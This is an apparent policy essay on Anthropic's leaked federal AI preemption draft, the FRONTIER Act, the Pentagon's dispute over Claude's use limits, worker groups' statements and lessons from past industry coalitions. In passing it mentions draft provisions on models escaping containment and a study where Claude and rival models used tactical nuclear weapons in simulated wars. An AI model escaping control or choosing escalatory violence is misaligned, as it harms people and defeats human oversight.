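The draft would override state laws on frontier labs' public disclosures, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim named three that it would override: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Illinois law differs mainly in requiring outside audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so the draft would replace those required audits with ones by self-certified evaluators. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

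It would not override state laws on child safety and civil rights. In the reply that Mowshowitz quoted, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, added whistleblower laws and ordinary state liability law to that list. He also wrote that ambiguous language would favor the states.

Discrimination law is therefore fairly well protected. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. That rule is part of the state's Human Rights Act, so an exception for civil-rights laws should cover it.

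The status of labor law is less certain. Stanciuc didn't list it among the overridden subjects, but it isn't among the exceptions either. A state law on workplace surveillance would probably survive because it regulates how an employer uses software, not how a lab tests a model. Unions would still be unwise to rely on that reading, since one more line in the list of exceptions would settle the matter.

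Copyright law is mostly federal, so authors could still sue Anthropic under a clause that overrides state laws. The state law most worth watching is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and disclose whether it includes copyrighted works. Anthropic says it wants a common standard for disclosing tests and incidents. That wouldn't affect AB 2013, but a carelessly written clause on "disclosure" could. Creative workers who want to know what a company copied could ask for an explicit exception for AB 2013.

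So the draft leaves out nearly everything the objectors want, as they would expect, but it overrides much less of what they already have. The laws it most obviously overrides are the AI safety laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a stronger bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

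It uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as Anthropic's draft but gives the government much more power. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model by making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and the company could challenge the order only afterward. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. If the company asks for a hearing, the secretary has to justify the order. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

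The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require evaluators to have a license, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and report their funding sources. They could lose the license if they stopped being independent or if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Optional, but labs must disclose their role | Register and certify themselves | Need a federal license |
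| Who can block a model | SB 53 creates no such power | A federal court, if Commerce proves its case | The secretary of commerce, with court review afterward |
| Laws it overrides | Local rules on catastrophic risk | State AI safety laws | State AI safety laws |
| New rules on jobs, workplace surveillance or copyright | None | None reported | None |

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right technology think tank, called the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far on frontier AI. He liked that it licenses evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so that methods can change with the technology.

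The bill has its own weaknesses. Officials could raise the thresholds that determine which companies it covers, but couldn't lower them. It also protects licensed evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law almost as much as Anthropic's draft would, and it targets the same three laws. But its exceptions are broader and more useful to the objectors, because they preserve laws that apply to everyone and rules for businesses that deploy or use AI. Most laws on workplace surveillance and automated hiring would fall into the second group.

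Politicians can also drop workforce provisions from a bill without a lab's help, as they did with the FRONTIER Act. The act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which had a separate title on the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Valerie Foushee co-chairs, opposed that draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, covers only one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It doesn't include the workforce title.

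Keeping a bill narrow makes sense because each added subject brings new opponents. But people whose concerns are left out have to wait for the next bill, and workers have no guarantee that there will be one. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed even the narrow bill as still in committee in September.

### The reaction from AI safety

Anthropic's usual allies were the loudest critics of its draft. Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and argued that it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

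Calvin's anger is particularly significant because Anthropic endorsed Encode's bill in 2025, then a year later circulated a federal draft that would override it. A lab's endorsement of a bill evidently does little to bind either the lab or the campaign behind the bill.

The draft also seemed to conflict with what Anthropic had been telling Congress. In June it had urged members not to block state AI laws unless they passed a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks," as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Hashim and Mowshowitz both thought the October text fell well short of that. For a union, even a rigorous federal law on catastrophes wouldn't make up for losing a state law on surveillance, so the scope of the preemption Anthropic would support matters more to workers than the rigor of the federal law.

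Hashim did find that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on companies' own security, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with the risks of automating AI research.

He and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had become more worried about officials abusing their power over Anthropic than about officials lacking power over the industry. The worry is reasonable after the government ordered two models taken offline in June. But the FRONTIER Act deals with it better, by requiring written reasons and expiry dates. Making the government win in court before it can act is a poor way to handle an emergency.

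### The promised rewrite

Cimino replied within days that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would clearly keep a role in setting evaluator standards and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the casualty and damage thresholds.

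He conceded less on blocking a model. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can when a workplace is very unsafe, but still to apply a "meaningful standard." Mowshowitz answered that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz also thought the comparison understated the danger, because an ordinary workplace accident can't make humanity lose control over its future.

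None of Cimino's promises concerned workers, copyright or discrimination. That is understandable, since Cimino was replying to AI safety advocates, who hadn't complained about those subjects. But it illustrates the objectors' point that the people who complain to Anthropic about a draft influence the next version. Unions and artists weren't prominent among them.

Dario Amodei published his second essay on slowing AI development in November. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic."

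In early December he defended the company's record in a long post on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) published in Chinese translation. Amodei admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the text as what looked like a complete bill, and that the preemption clause was too broad. He strongly rejected the suggestion that the company wouldn't support tough rules. It would support five things, he wrote:

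- risk assessments inside each company;
- mandatory testing and audits;
- outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's;
- a waiting period to slow the use of AI to build better AI;
- a power to delay or block a model on safety grounds.

He also wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor that states could build on. If Anthropic keeps to that, most of the objection to preemption no longer applies, and SB 53 could survive alongside a federal law. But he offered no new bill text. He said Anthropic would support or seek to amend state and federal bills in line with its principles, and that people would soon see it keep its word.

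All five measures concern dangerous models, and none would do much for a screenwriter or a warehouse worker.

### Jobs in Anthropic's other proposals

Anthropic did address jobs in an economic framework it published in June 2026 alongside its safety proposals. It suggested wage insurance, which usually covers part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one, as well as capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* found this framework less detailed than the safety one, with funding and implementation left for later.

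These ideas would help people after they lost their jobs, but they wouldn't give workers the say at work that unions want or limit how employers monitor staff. Anthropic also turned its safety ideas into a bill and took it to congressional offices, but it doesn't appear to have done the same for wage insurance. A campaign that wants to test the company's interest in workers could ask it to draft a wage insurance bill.

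### The Illinois liability bill

The best evidence against the objection comes from Illinois. WIRED reported in April 2026 that Anthropic opposed SB 3444, a bill that OpenAI supported. The bill would have protected developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

Anthropic opposed the legal shield in SB 3444, which might one day have saved it billions of dollars. A company that supported regulation only when it was cheap would have welcomed the bill or kept quiet. Anthropic's opposition is better evidence of good faith than its endorsement of SB 53, which mostly required what it was already doing. That opposition was also useful to a campaign against SB 3444.

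But SB 3444 was another bill about catastrophes, so Anthropic's opposition to it is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a bill on wages or surveillance. It is also easier for a company to accept liability for a future disaster than for something it has already done. Anthropic already faces copyright lawsuits, and it has settled one large case and is fighting the others.

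## Backing Anthropic on one issue: the Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for every lawful purpose, and several groups of technology workers urged their own employers to refuse as well. Some of these groups oppose all military work, including Anthropic's. They supported the company only on this decision, but news reports soon described them as its supporters.

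### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic is a willing military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the armed forces and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon). But Anthropic had never agreed to Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He objected to the weapons because current models are too unreliable, but he thought they might "prove critical for our national defense" in the future.

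In January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and it refused a day early. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label that keeps a supplier's products out of military systems. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected.

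The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which the majority read as not requiring a bad motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

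On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would.

The appeals ruling makes it harder to persuade other companies to follow Anthropic's example. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. While the ruling stands, a company that refuses such demands could lose much more than one contract.

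### What the worker groups wrote

Seven groups published their first joint statement on February 27, the day of the deadline. They included the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large union; the Alphabet Workers Union, CWA's local at Google's parent company; and No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against Google's and Amazon's work for the Israeli government. Others represented workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The seven don't speak for all of labor, which is divided over AI.

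The full text, in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026), defends Anthropic's two limits and calls the Pentagon's ultimatum "intimidation." It demands that executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon "reject the Pentagon's advances" and tell workers about contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agencies. The groups also want Congress to pass a law, and they invite other workers to organize.

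The statement reports Anthropic's refusal in one neutral sentence. It doesn't thank or praise the company, or suggest that anyone use Claude. The groups also want more than Anthropic does on several points.

| | Anthropic | The joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Refuses mass surveillance of Americans but supports lawful foreign intelligence | Objects to mass surveillance "here and abroad" |
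| Autonomous weapons | Refuses for now, because models are unreliable | Objects to any AI weapon that kills without human oversight |
| Other military work | Wants to continue it | Tells three companies to "reject the Pentagon's advances" |
| Immigration agencies | Not part of the dispute | Wants contracts disclosed |

"Reject the Pentagon's advances" could mean refusing these particular terms or refusing the work altogether. That vagueness may have helped groups with different views to sign. Alphabet Workers Union (2026) was clearer in its own press release that day, saying that its members' employers "should not be in the business of war." The union also wrongly said that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop "all AI safety guardrails," when the Pentagon wanted it to drop two limits.

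The CWA also kept its distance from Anthropic. In an article on the dispute, it wrote only that Amodei had "signaled his reluctance," which understates his flat refusal. The same article described a study in which Claude and two rival models played opponents in simulated wars, and all three used tactical nuclear weapons. The union's president, Claude Cummings Jr., promised to raise the matter with Microsoft's management.

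But the joint statement doesn't criticize Anthropic either. Its signers accuse their own employers of complicity in "mass atrocities and war crimes," but mention without comment that Claude was the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified operations. One could fairly say they exempt a lab from the criticism they make of their employers.

The signers had a decent reason to address Google, Microsoft and Amazon rather than Anthropic. They have members or supporters at those companies, where they can put pressure on executives, and Anthropic had already done what they were asking for. Their appeal also extends to the frontier labs in which those companies invest, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so the appeal would cover Anthropic if it later changed its mind. But one more sentence asking Anthropic to disclose its own military work would have made that clear.

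### Venezuela and Iran

Other writers on the left thought Anthropic deserved no credit. Truthdig's *Why Anthropic’s Anti-War Rhetoric Is a Charade* called its stand "pure theater." It cited a November 2024 partnership that offered Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir, a data company that works closely with the military, and a $200 million Pentagon contract the following July. *Garbage In, Carnage Out* (Futrelle, 2026) called the company an "enthusiastic, voluntary participant in Trump's war machine." In *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Kill People Without Checks* (Lorenz, 2026), an AI ethics expert warned against "falling for the theatrics."

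These writers are right that Anthropic supplied the military willingly, as it says so itself. Their claims about particular operations need more care.

The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing anonymous sources, that the military had used Claude through Palantir in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The article, which To Vima republished, didn't specify what Claude had done. Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Axios then found two sources of its own. Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny that Claude was used. Claude's involvement is likely, but its role is unknown, and nobody has shown that it helped choose what to bomb.

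A senior administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which worried the Pentagon because it suggested the company might disapprove. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had expressed no such concerns to its partners beyond routine technical discussions, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation. These denials were meant to reassure the Pentagon, but they support the critics because, if they are true, Anthropic didn't object to the raid.

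The evidence is stronger for Iran, which the United States attacked the day after Trump's ban. The Washington Post reported that the military hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that includes Claude. Three people familiar with Maven described its role in targeting, according to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Futurism's *Killer Claude* credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting Claude's use in Iran.

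Accounts differ about what Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Post's figure was for targets the military struck. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described a still smaller role, scanning and summarizing documents. In all these accounts Claude was part of the targeting process, so anyone who objects to military AI in principle would object to its role in any of them.

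Futrelle went too far in blaming Claude and Palantir for the deaths of children in the bombing of an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, where Iranian officials counted at least 175 dead. A week after his article, the Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had traced the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Most of these sources are anonymous and the findings were preliminary, but they all suggest that Claude was not the cause.

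Futrelle has a better argument about the limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic wants a person to make the final decision, but that person may just approve whatever the machine recommends. He cites a 2024 investigation of Israel's AI targeting in Gaza, in which one source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. Anthropic's rule would allow such brief reviews. The speed of the war in Iran makes this worry more pressing. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

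Anthropic's refusal was genuine, even though it covered very little of the company's military work. Anthropic gave up a contract worth up to $200 million, and in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) it said that hundreds of millions of dollars in business were in doubt. That was affordable for a company then valued at $380 billion, and Claude's app went to the top of the download charts. But the appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by May, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar Pentagon deals, and only Anthropic had refused.

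### Supporting the refusal without the company

None of the critics' findings invalidates the worker groups' approach. The groups supported one thing Anthropic had done, gave their own reasons, and asked other companies to do it too. Those reasons don't depend on Anthropic's character, so someone who thinks Claude should never have been in Maven can still want Google to refuse to build autonomous weapons.

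The statement involves much less commitment than a partnership. Anthropic didn't draft or sign it, and it doesn't prevent the CWA from denouncing the company soon afterward. Employees of Google and OpenAI went further in March by filing a court brief that backed Anthropic's legal fight, though they signed in a personal capacity.

On March 30, several of the same groups, joined by others, issued a second statement that didn't mention Anthropic. The groups asked Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data without a warrant and to ban the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei had complained about the same purchases a month earlier. Once the deadline had passed and Anthropic was no longer the focus of the news, the groups could more easily agree with him on the policy without bringing up his company.

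The first statement failed in its immediate aim, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon all made deals with the Pentagon. But it may have helped with organizing. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, and DeepMind workers turned to a British union to try to end the American and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI. Praising Anthropic, which had no power over those contracts, would probably not have worked any better.

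### How it became support for Anthropic

The method depends on other people repeating the distinction, and reporters often didn't. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic had won "a vote of support from Silicon Valley workers." It quoted the joint statement accurately further down, but it also covered a separate letter from Google and OpenAI employees, so the two read as one show of support.

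Wilkins wrote in *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration* that groups representing over 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked those companies to "join Anthropic." The number is probably the CWA's entire membership, most of whom work in other industries. Anyone who read only the first lines of either article would reasonably have concluded that a great many union members admired Anthropic.

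Anthropic could also have used the worker groups' statement in its publicity, though there is little sign that it did. On the day the groups' statement appeared, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) thanked "industry peers, policymakers, veterans, and members of the public" for their support. It didn't name the groups, and Anthropic, which hoped to keep its military customers, had good reason not to quote opponents of military work. But the general thanks could easily include the groups, which had no way to decline it.

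Anthropic's position also kept changing after the groups had supported it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (March 5, 2026), Amodei offered to provide Claude to the Pentagon at nominal cost during "major combat operations" and wrote that the company had "much more in common" with the department than differences. This was consistent with his earlier statements, but he was offering to help with a war that many of the signers presumably opposed, less than a week after reporters had counted them on his side.

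A group can make this misreading harder by criticizing Anthropic in the same sentence that supports it. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organizations, told Bloomberg that Anthropic's limits were "a bare minimum of responsible conduct, not cause for celebration." The newsletter Nonzero did something similar at greater length, rooting for Anthropic against government bullying while warning readers that Amodei was not the hero they were looking for.

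Criticizing Anthropic in the joint statement might have distracted from the ultimatum on the one day when Anthropic's rivals were deciding what to do. The worker groups could have avoided most of that distraction by limiting the criticism to one line saying they also opposed Anthropic's other military work.

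## What exempting one lab costs and what it gains

The worker groups in the Pentagon dispute supported a single decision and had no obligation to Anthropic afterward. A campaign that exempts the company from criticism for months or years takes a bigger risk, and usually hopes for something in return. For advocates on the left, allies could leave, demands could drop out of the bill, the campaign could lose credibility, and the lab could stop worrying about what the campaign will say. They could gain a divided industry, technical credibility with legislators, or money.

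### What a campaign can lose

The clearest case of allies leaving involves OpenAI. In March 2026 the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked advocacy groups to endorse its policy priorities. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* reports that OpenAI was funding the coalition and that some of the people involved hadn't known. The discovery gave one nonprofit leader "a very grimy feeling." At least two groups withdrew, according to the Wikiwand entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, which is based on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. The newspaper described the priorities as vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups probably left because of OpenAI's funding and the secrecy about it.

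A campaign that treats Anthropic as a partner could also lose allies. California's teachers' federation keeps its officers away from events that education technology companies sponsor, and Justice Democrats rejects election money from every AI company. Other unions wouldn't mind. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. He also notes that Randi Weingarten's teachers' union doesn't support a national moratorium on data centers, although she appeared at the event where Bernie Sanders presented one. How much the lost allies would matter therefore depends on which ones the campaign needs.

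Campaigns can drop demands that a partner lab would oppose, even if the lab never asks them to. Campaign staff who know that Anthropic defends unlicensed training in court can guess that a licensing clause would end its support, and so never write one. This is hard to document because campaigns rarely publish the clauses they decided against. Unions can limit the damage by pursuing their own bills, as long as the safety law doesn't override what they win. In September 2026, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, California unions were again pressing him to approve rules on AI at work, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026).

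A campaign that attacks Meta for using pirated books but doesn't mention Anthropic's use of them loses credibility, because opponents can say it works for a competitor. The campaign also has to defend or awkwardly ignore the lab's later actions, which in the past two years would have included loosening a safety policy, training on consumers' chats by default and circulating the leaked draft bill.

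The most serious loss is probably leverage. Within four days of the draft's publication, after what Stanciuc described as days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption language in it. Pressure also seems to have worked on OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, without any partnership. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation. After an intense backlash, he decided not to give the rest, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). He may have had other reasons, but a lab that expects no criticism would not fear such a backlash.

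Encode, one of the draft's angriest critics, had co-sponsored the California bill that Anthropic endorsed, and that history probably gave its criticism more weight. A friendly group that still criticizes a lab may have more influence than a hostile one, but it loses that influence if it promises to keep quiet or acts as if it had.

### What a campaign can gain

Legislators find it much harder to believe that no lab could comply with a bill when one lab refuses to join the others in opposing it. Anthropic, which has called for mandatory audits, split from its rivals over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that the proposal could set a new standard for AI regulation. Anthropic also divided the industry by opposing the Illinois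 liability shield.

This is the most valuable of the three gains, and a campaign can often get it without exempting the lab from criticism. Anthropic has its own reasons to support some rules, including its reputation and its belief that AI is dangerous, and those reasons still apply when a union criticizes its contractors' pay. Still, people inside a company who argue for supporting regulation need to show that it brings some benefit. Their colleagues may see little point in endorsing a bill if that draws the same attacks as lobbying against it. Campaigns therefore have a decent reason to give a company credit when it does something useful, but little reason to keep quiet about everything else.

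Labs can also tell legislators what is technically feasible. After Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalize what many labs already did, it was hard to call the bill's requirements impossible. But legislators may then treat the lab's current practice as the most they can ask for. Independent evaluators can correct this if they have enough access to judge what more is feasible.

Money is different, because the campaign gets it only if the lab chooses to give it. Anthropic gave a large part of what Public First Action has raised, and the group's main rival has raised even more. Small groups need such money far more than a large union does, because the union collects dues every month.

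### Why labor and a safety group can disagree about the same deal

Two sensible groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same deal with a lab. A hypothetical bill with rules on catastrophic risk and workplace surveillance has a 30% chance of passing. A lab offers to support it if the sponsors remove the surveillance rules, and this deal would raise the chance to 45%. Labor considers the full bill worth 100 points and the reduced one worth 60. A safety group cares only about the catastrophic-risk rules, so it gives both versions 100. Multiplying each version's worth by its chance of passing shows that the deal lowers labor's expected value from 30 points to 27 but raises the safety group's from 30 to 45.

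| | Chance of passing | Worth to labor | Labor's expected value | Worth to the safety group | Safety group's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bill, without the lab | 30% | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Reduced bill, with the lab | 45% | 60 | 27 | 100 | 45 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

Under the deal, labor loses 3 points and the safety group gains 15. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but the safety group may think labor would rather lose than compromise, and labor may think its allies have betrayed it.

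The break-even point is easy to derive. Call the old chance *p*, the new chance *q*, the full bill's worth *V*, and the share of that worth which survives *s*. Labor gains from the deal if

*q* × *s* × *V* > *p* × *V*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *V* leaves

*s* > *p* / *q*

So the reduced bill is worth it only if the share of value labor keeps is greater than the old chance of passing divided by the new one. Here that ratio is 30/45, or two-thirds, and labor keeps only 60%. With a 60% share, the lab's support would have to raise the chance of passing above 50%.

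The formula also shows when a lab's help is worth a concession. If a bill has a 10% chance of passing without the lab and 30% with it, labor gains by keeping anything over a third of the bill's value. If the lab raises the chance only from 60% to 70%, labor needs to keep 86%. Advocates should concede less as a bill's chances without the lab improve. Hashim made a similar complaint about the leaked draft, saying that Anthropic offered weaker rules when Congress, after a summer of AI incidents, was more open to strong ones than it had been in June.

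If the bill fails, labor may still have a chance to try again next year. If labor values that chance at 20 points, the expected value is 44 without the lab (30 plus 70% of 20) and 38 with it (27 plus 55% of 20), so the deal lowers the expected value by 6 points instead of 3. If the reduced bill also preempts state protections worth 15 points to labor, it is worth only 45 when it passes, and the expected value in the table drops from 27 to about 20.

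The same reasoning can favor the deal. A first law sometimes makes a second one easier to pass. If that adds 10 points to the reduced bill, labor's expected value in the table rises to 31.5, and labor should accept the deal. Much of the disagreement between incrementalists and their critics is about these later effects, which nobody can measure well.

A safety group that wants labor's support could also make a serious promise to lobby for a separate surveillance bill in return. Both groups would be better off if labor valued that promise at more than the 3 points it lost. In California in 2025, for example, SB 53's campaigners could have put real effort into SB 7.

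None of this applies to a bill that never included labor provisions. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 did not remove any, so a union that objects to the bill's narrow scope should raise that with the sponsors.

### Studies of lobbying coalitions

Whether unlikely allies help each other win seems to depend on how much lobbying an issue attracts. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) examined 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She compared how far each coalition got the policy it wanted with how many different kinds of interests it united. More diverse coalitions did significantly better on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little.

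She argues that when many groups are fighting over an issue, politicians worry about passing a law that lacks broad support, and an alliance of businesses and nonprofits reassures them. The alliance's members also have more reason to put up with each other. When few groups are involved, working together is still difficult, but politicians care less about this sign of broad support.

AI regulation is a crowded fight in this sense because AI companies and their opponents have spent heavily on lobbying and elections. Voters may not rank the issue highly, but Junk's measure concerns lobbyists. Her result therefore gives some support to working with a lab, and just as much to keeping the unions. A coalition that gains Anthropic and loses teachers, actors and novelists could easily become less diverse.

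In *Success through cooperation* (2019), also based on five European countries, Junk found that cooperation especially helps advocates with few resources of their own. A small AI ethics group may therefore benefit from cooperating, although its partners needn't include a lab. In a study of agency rulemaking summarized by PoliSciData, which covered advocacy for people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, joining a coalition didn't by itself predict influence, but belonging to a diverse or well-funded one did.

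These studies have an important limitation for labor. Junk measured whether coalitions got what they asked for, so a coalition that drops its demand for surveillance rules before lobbying and then wins everything else could count as a complete success. The studies also didn't test what happens when a campaign spares a company from criticism. Successful coalitions may have chosen issues that were easier to win.

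### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Opponents of partnership can cite tobacco as a precedent. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products in a law that major health groups and Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, both supported. According to Givel (2005), supporters of an earlier version argued that it would "protect kids and save lives." They believed they could win FDA authority only by compromising with the company.

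*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists what each side got from the tobacco law. Health groups won limits on marketing to young people, a ban on many flavorings, large graphic warnings, and FDA power to reduce nicotine. The law also let states regulate cigarette advertising again, which Congress had prevented since 1965. In return, the law barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring zero nicotine, exempted menthol from the flavor ban, and took away states' power to set their own product standards. It also gave the industry three nonvoting seats on the 12-member scientific committee that advises the FDA.

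Glantz and his co-authors also warned that the law could help Philip Morris repair its reputation. In the mid-1990s, the company had begun an 11-year plan to be seen as a "responsible company." Its internal documents, made public through lawsuits, describe working with health groups it considered moderate in order to isolate the others. In the company's own market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).

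The 1965 compromise is a stronger cautionary example than the 2009 one. Health advocates got a small printed warning on each cigarette pack, and the industry got 44 years of protection from state and local limits on advertising. A similar trade in AI would be a modest federal disclosure rule that blocked state rules for decades. Glantz and colleagues also noted that advocates negotiated the main terms of the 2009 law while they expected Republicans to stay in power, and didn't reopen them after the 2008 election.

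Even when one company supports a law, others in its industry can delay or block its provisions in court. Cigarette companies sued over the graphic warnings, and an appeals court struck them down in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but litigation was still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

But Anthropic isn't much like Philip Morris in the ways that matter most. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and health groups wanted fewer people to buy them. Many AI safety advocates, by contrast, use Claude and would rather see Anthropic lead the field than Meta. A federal court found that Philip Morris and other companies had committed racketeering by knowingly deceiving the public about smoking. Anthropic has lost in court over pirated books, but it publicly warns about its product's worst dangers.

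The comparison with tobacco is strongest on reputation. A company can profit from looking like the responsible one even if it is sincere, and a campaign that praises it adds to that profit. Anti-smoking campaigns have also won without the industry's support. Congress made short airline flights smoke-free in 1988 and extended the ban to longer ones the next year, over the tobacco companies' strong opposition.

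### The US Climate Action Partnership

One precedent is a climate partnership that failed to get any law passed. In 2007 large corporations and environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to agree on a "cap and trade" bill, which would limit carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The environmental groups had decided to work with industry instead of fighting it directly, and by the end of 2008 the partnership had 32 members, according to the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley. The House passed a bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but no version came close to the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and the effort ended in July 2010.

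In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the partnership was unequal from the start. A corporation in USCAP could negotiate the most favorable bill possible while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against it, so it would do fairly well whether or not the bill passed. The environmental groups had no such fallback, and they wanted a law far more than their partners did. In such a bargain, she wrote, "the needy, inflexible side will surely give more." If the groups pushed publicly for tougher terms, the deal would collapse, so they kept making concessions, including free permits for polluters.

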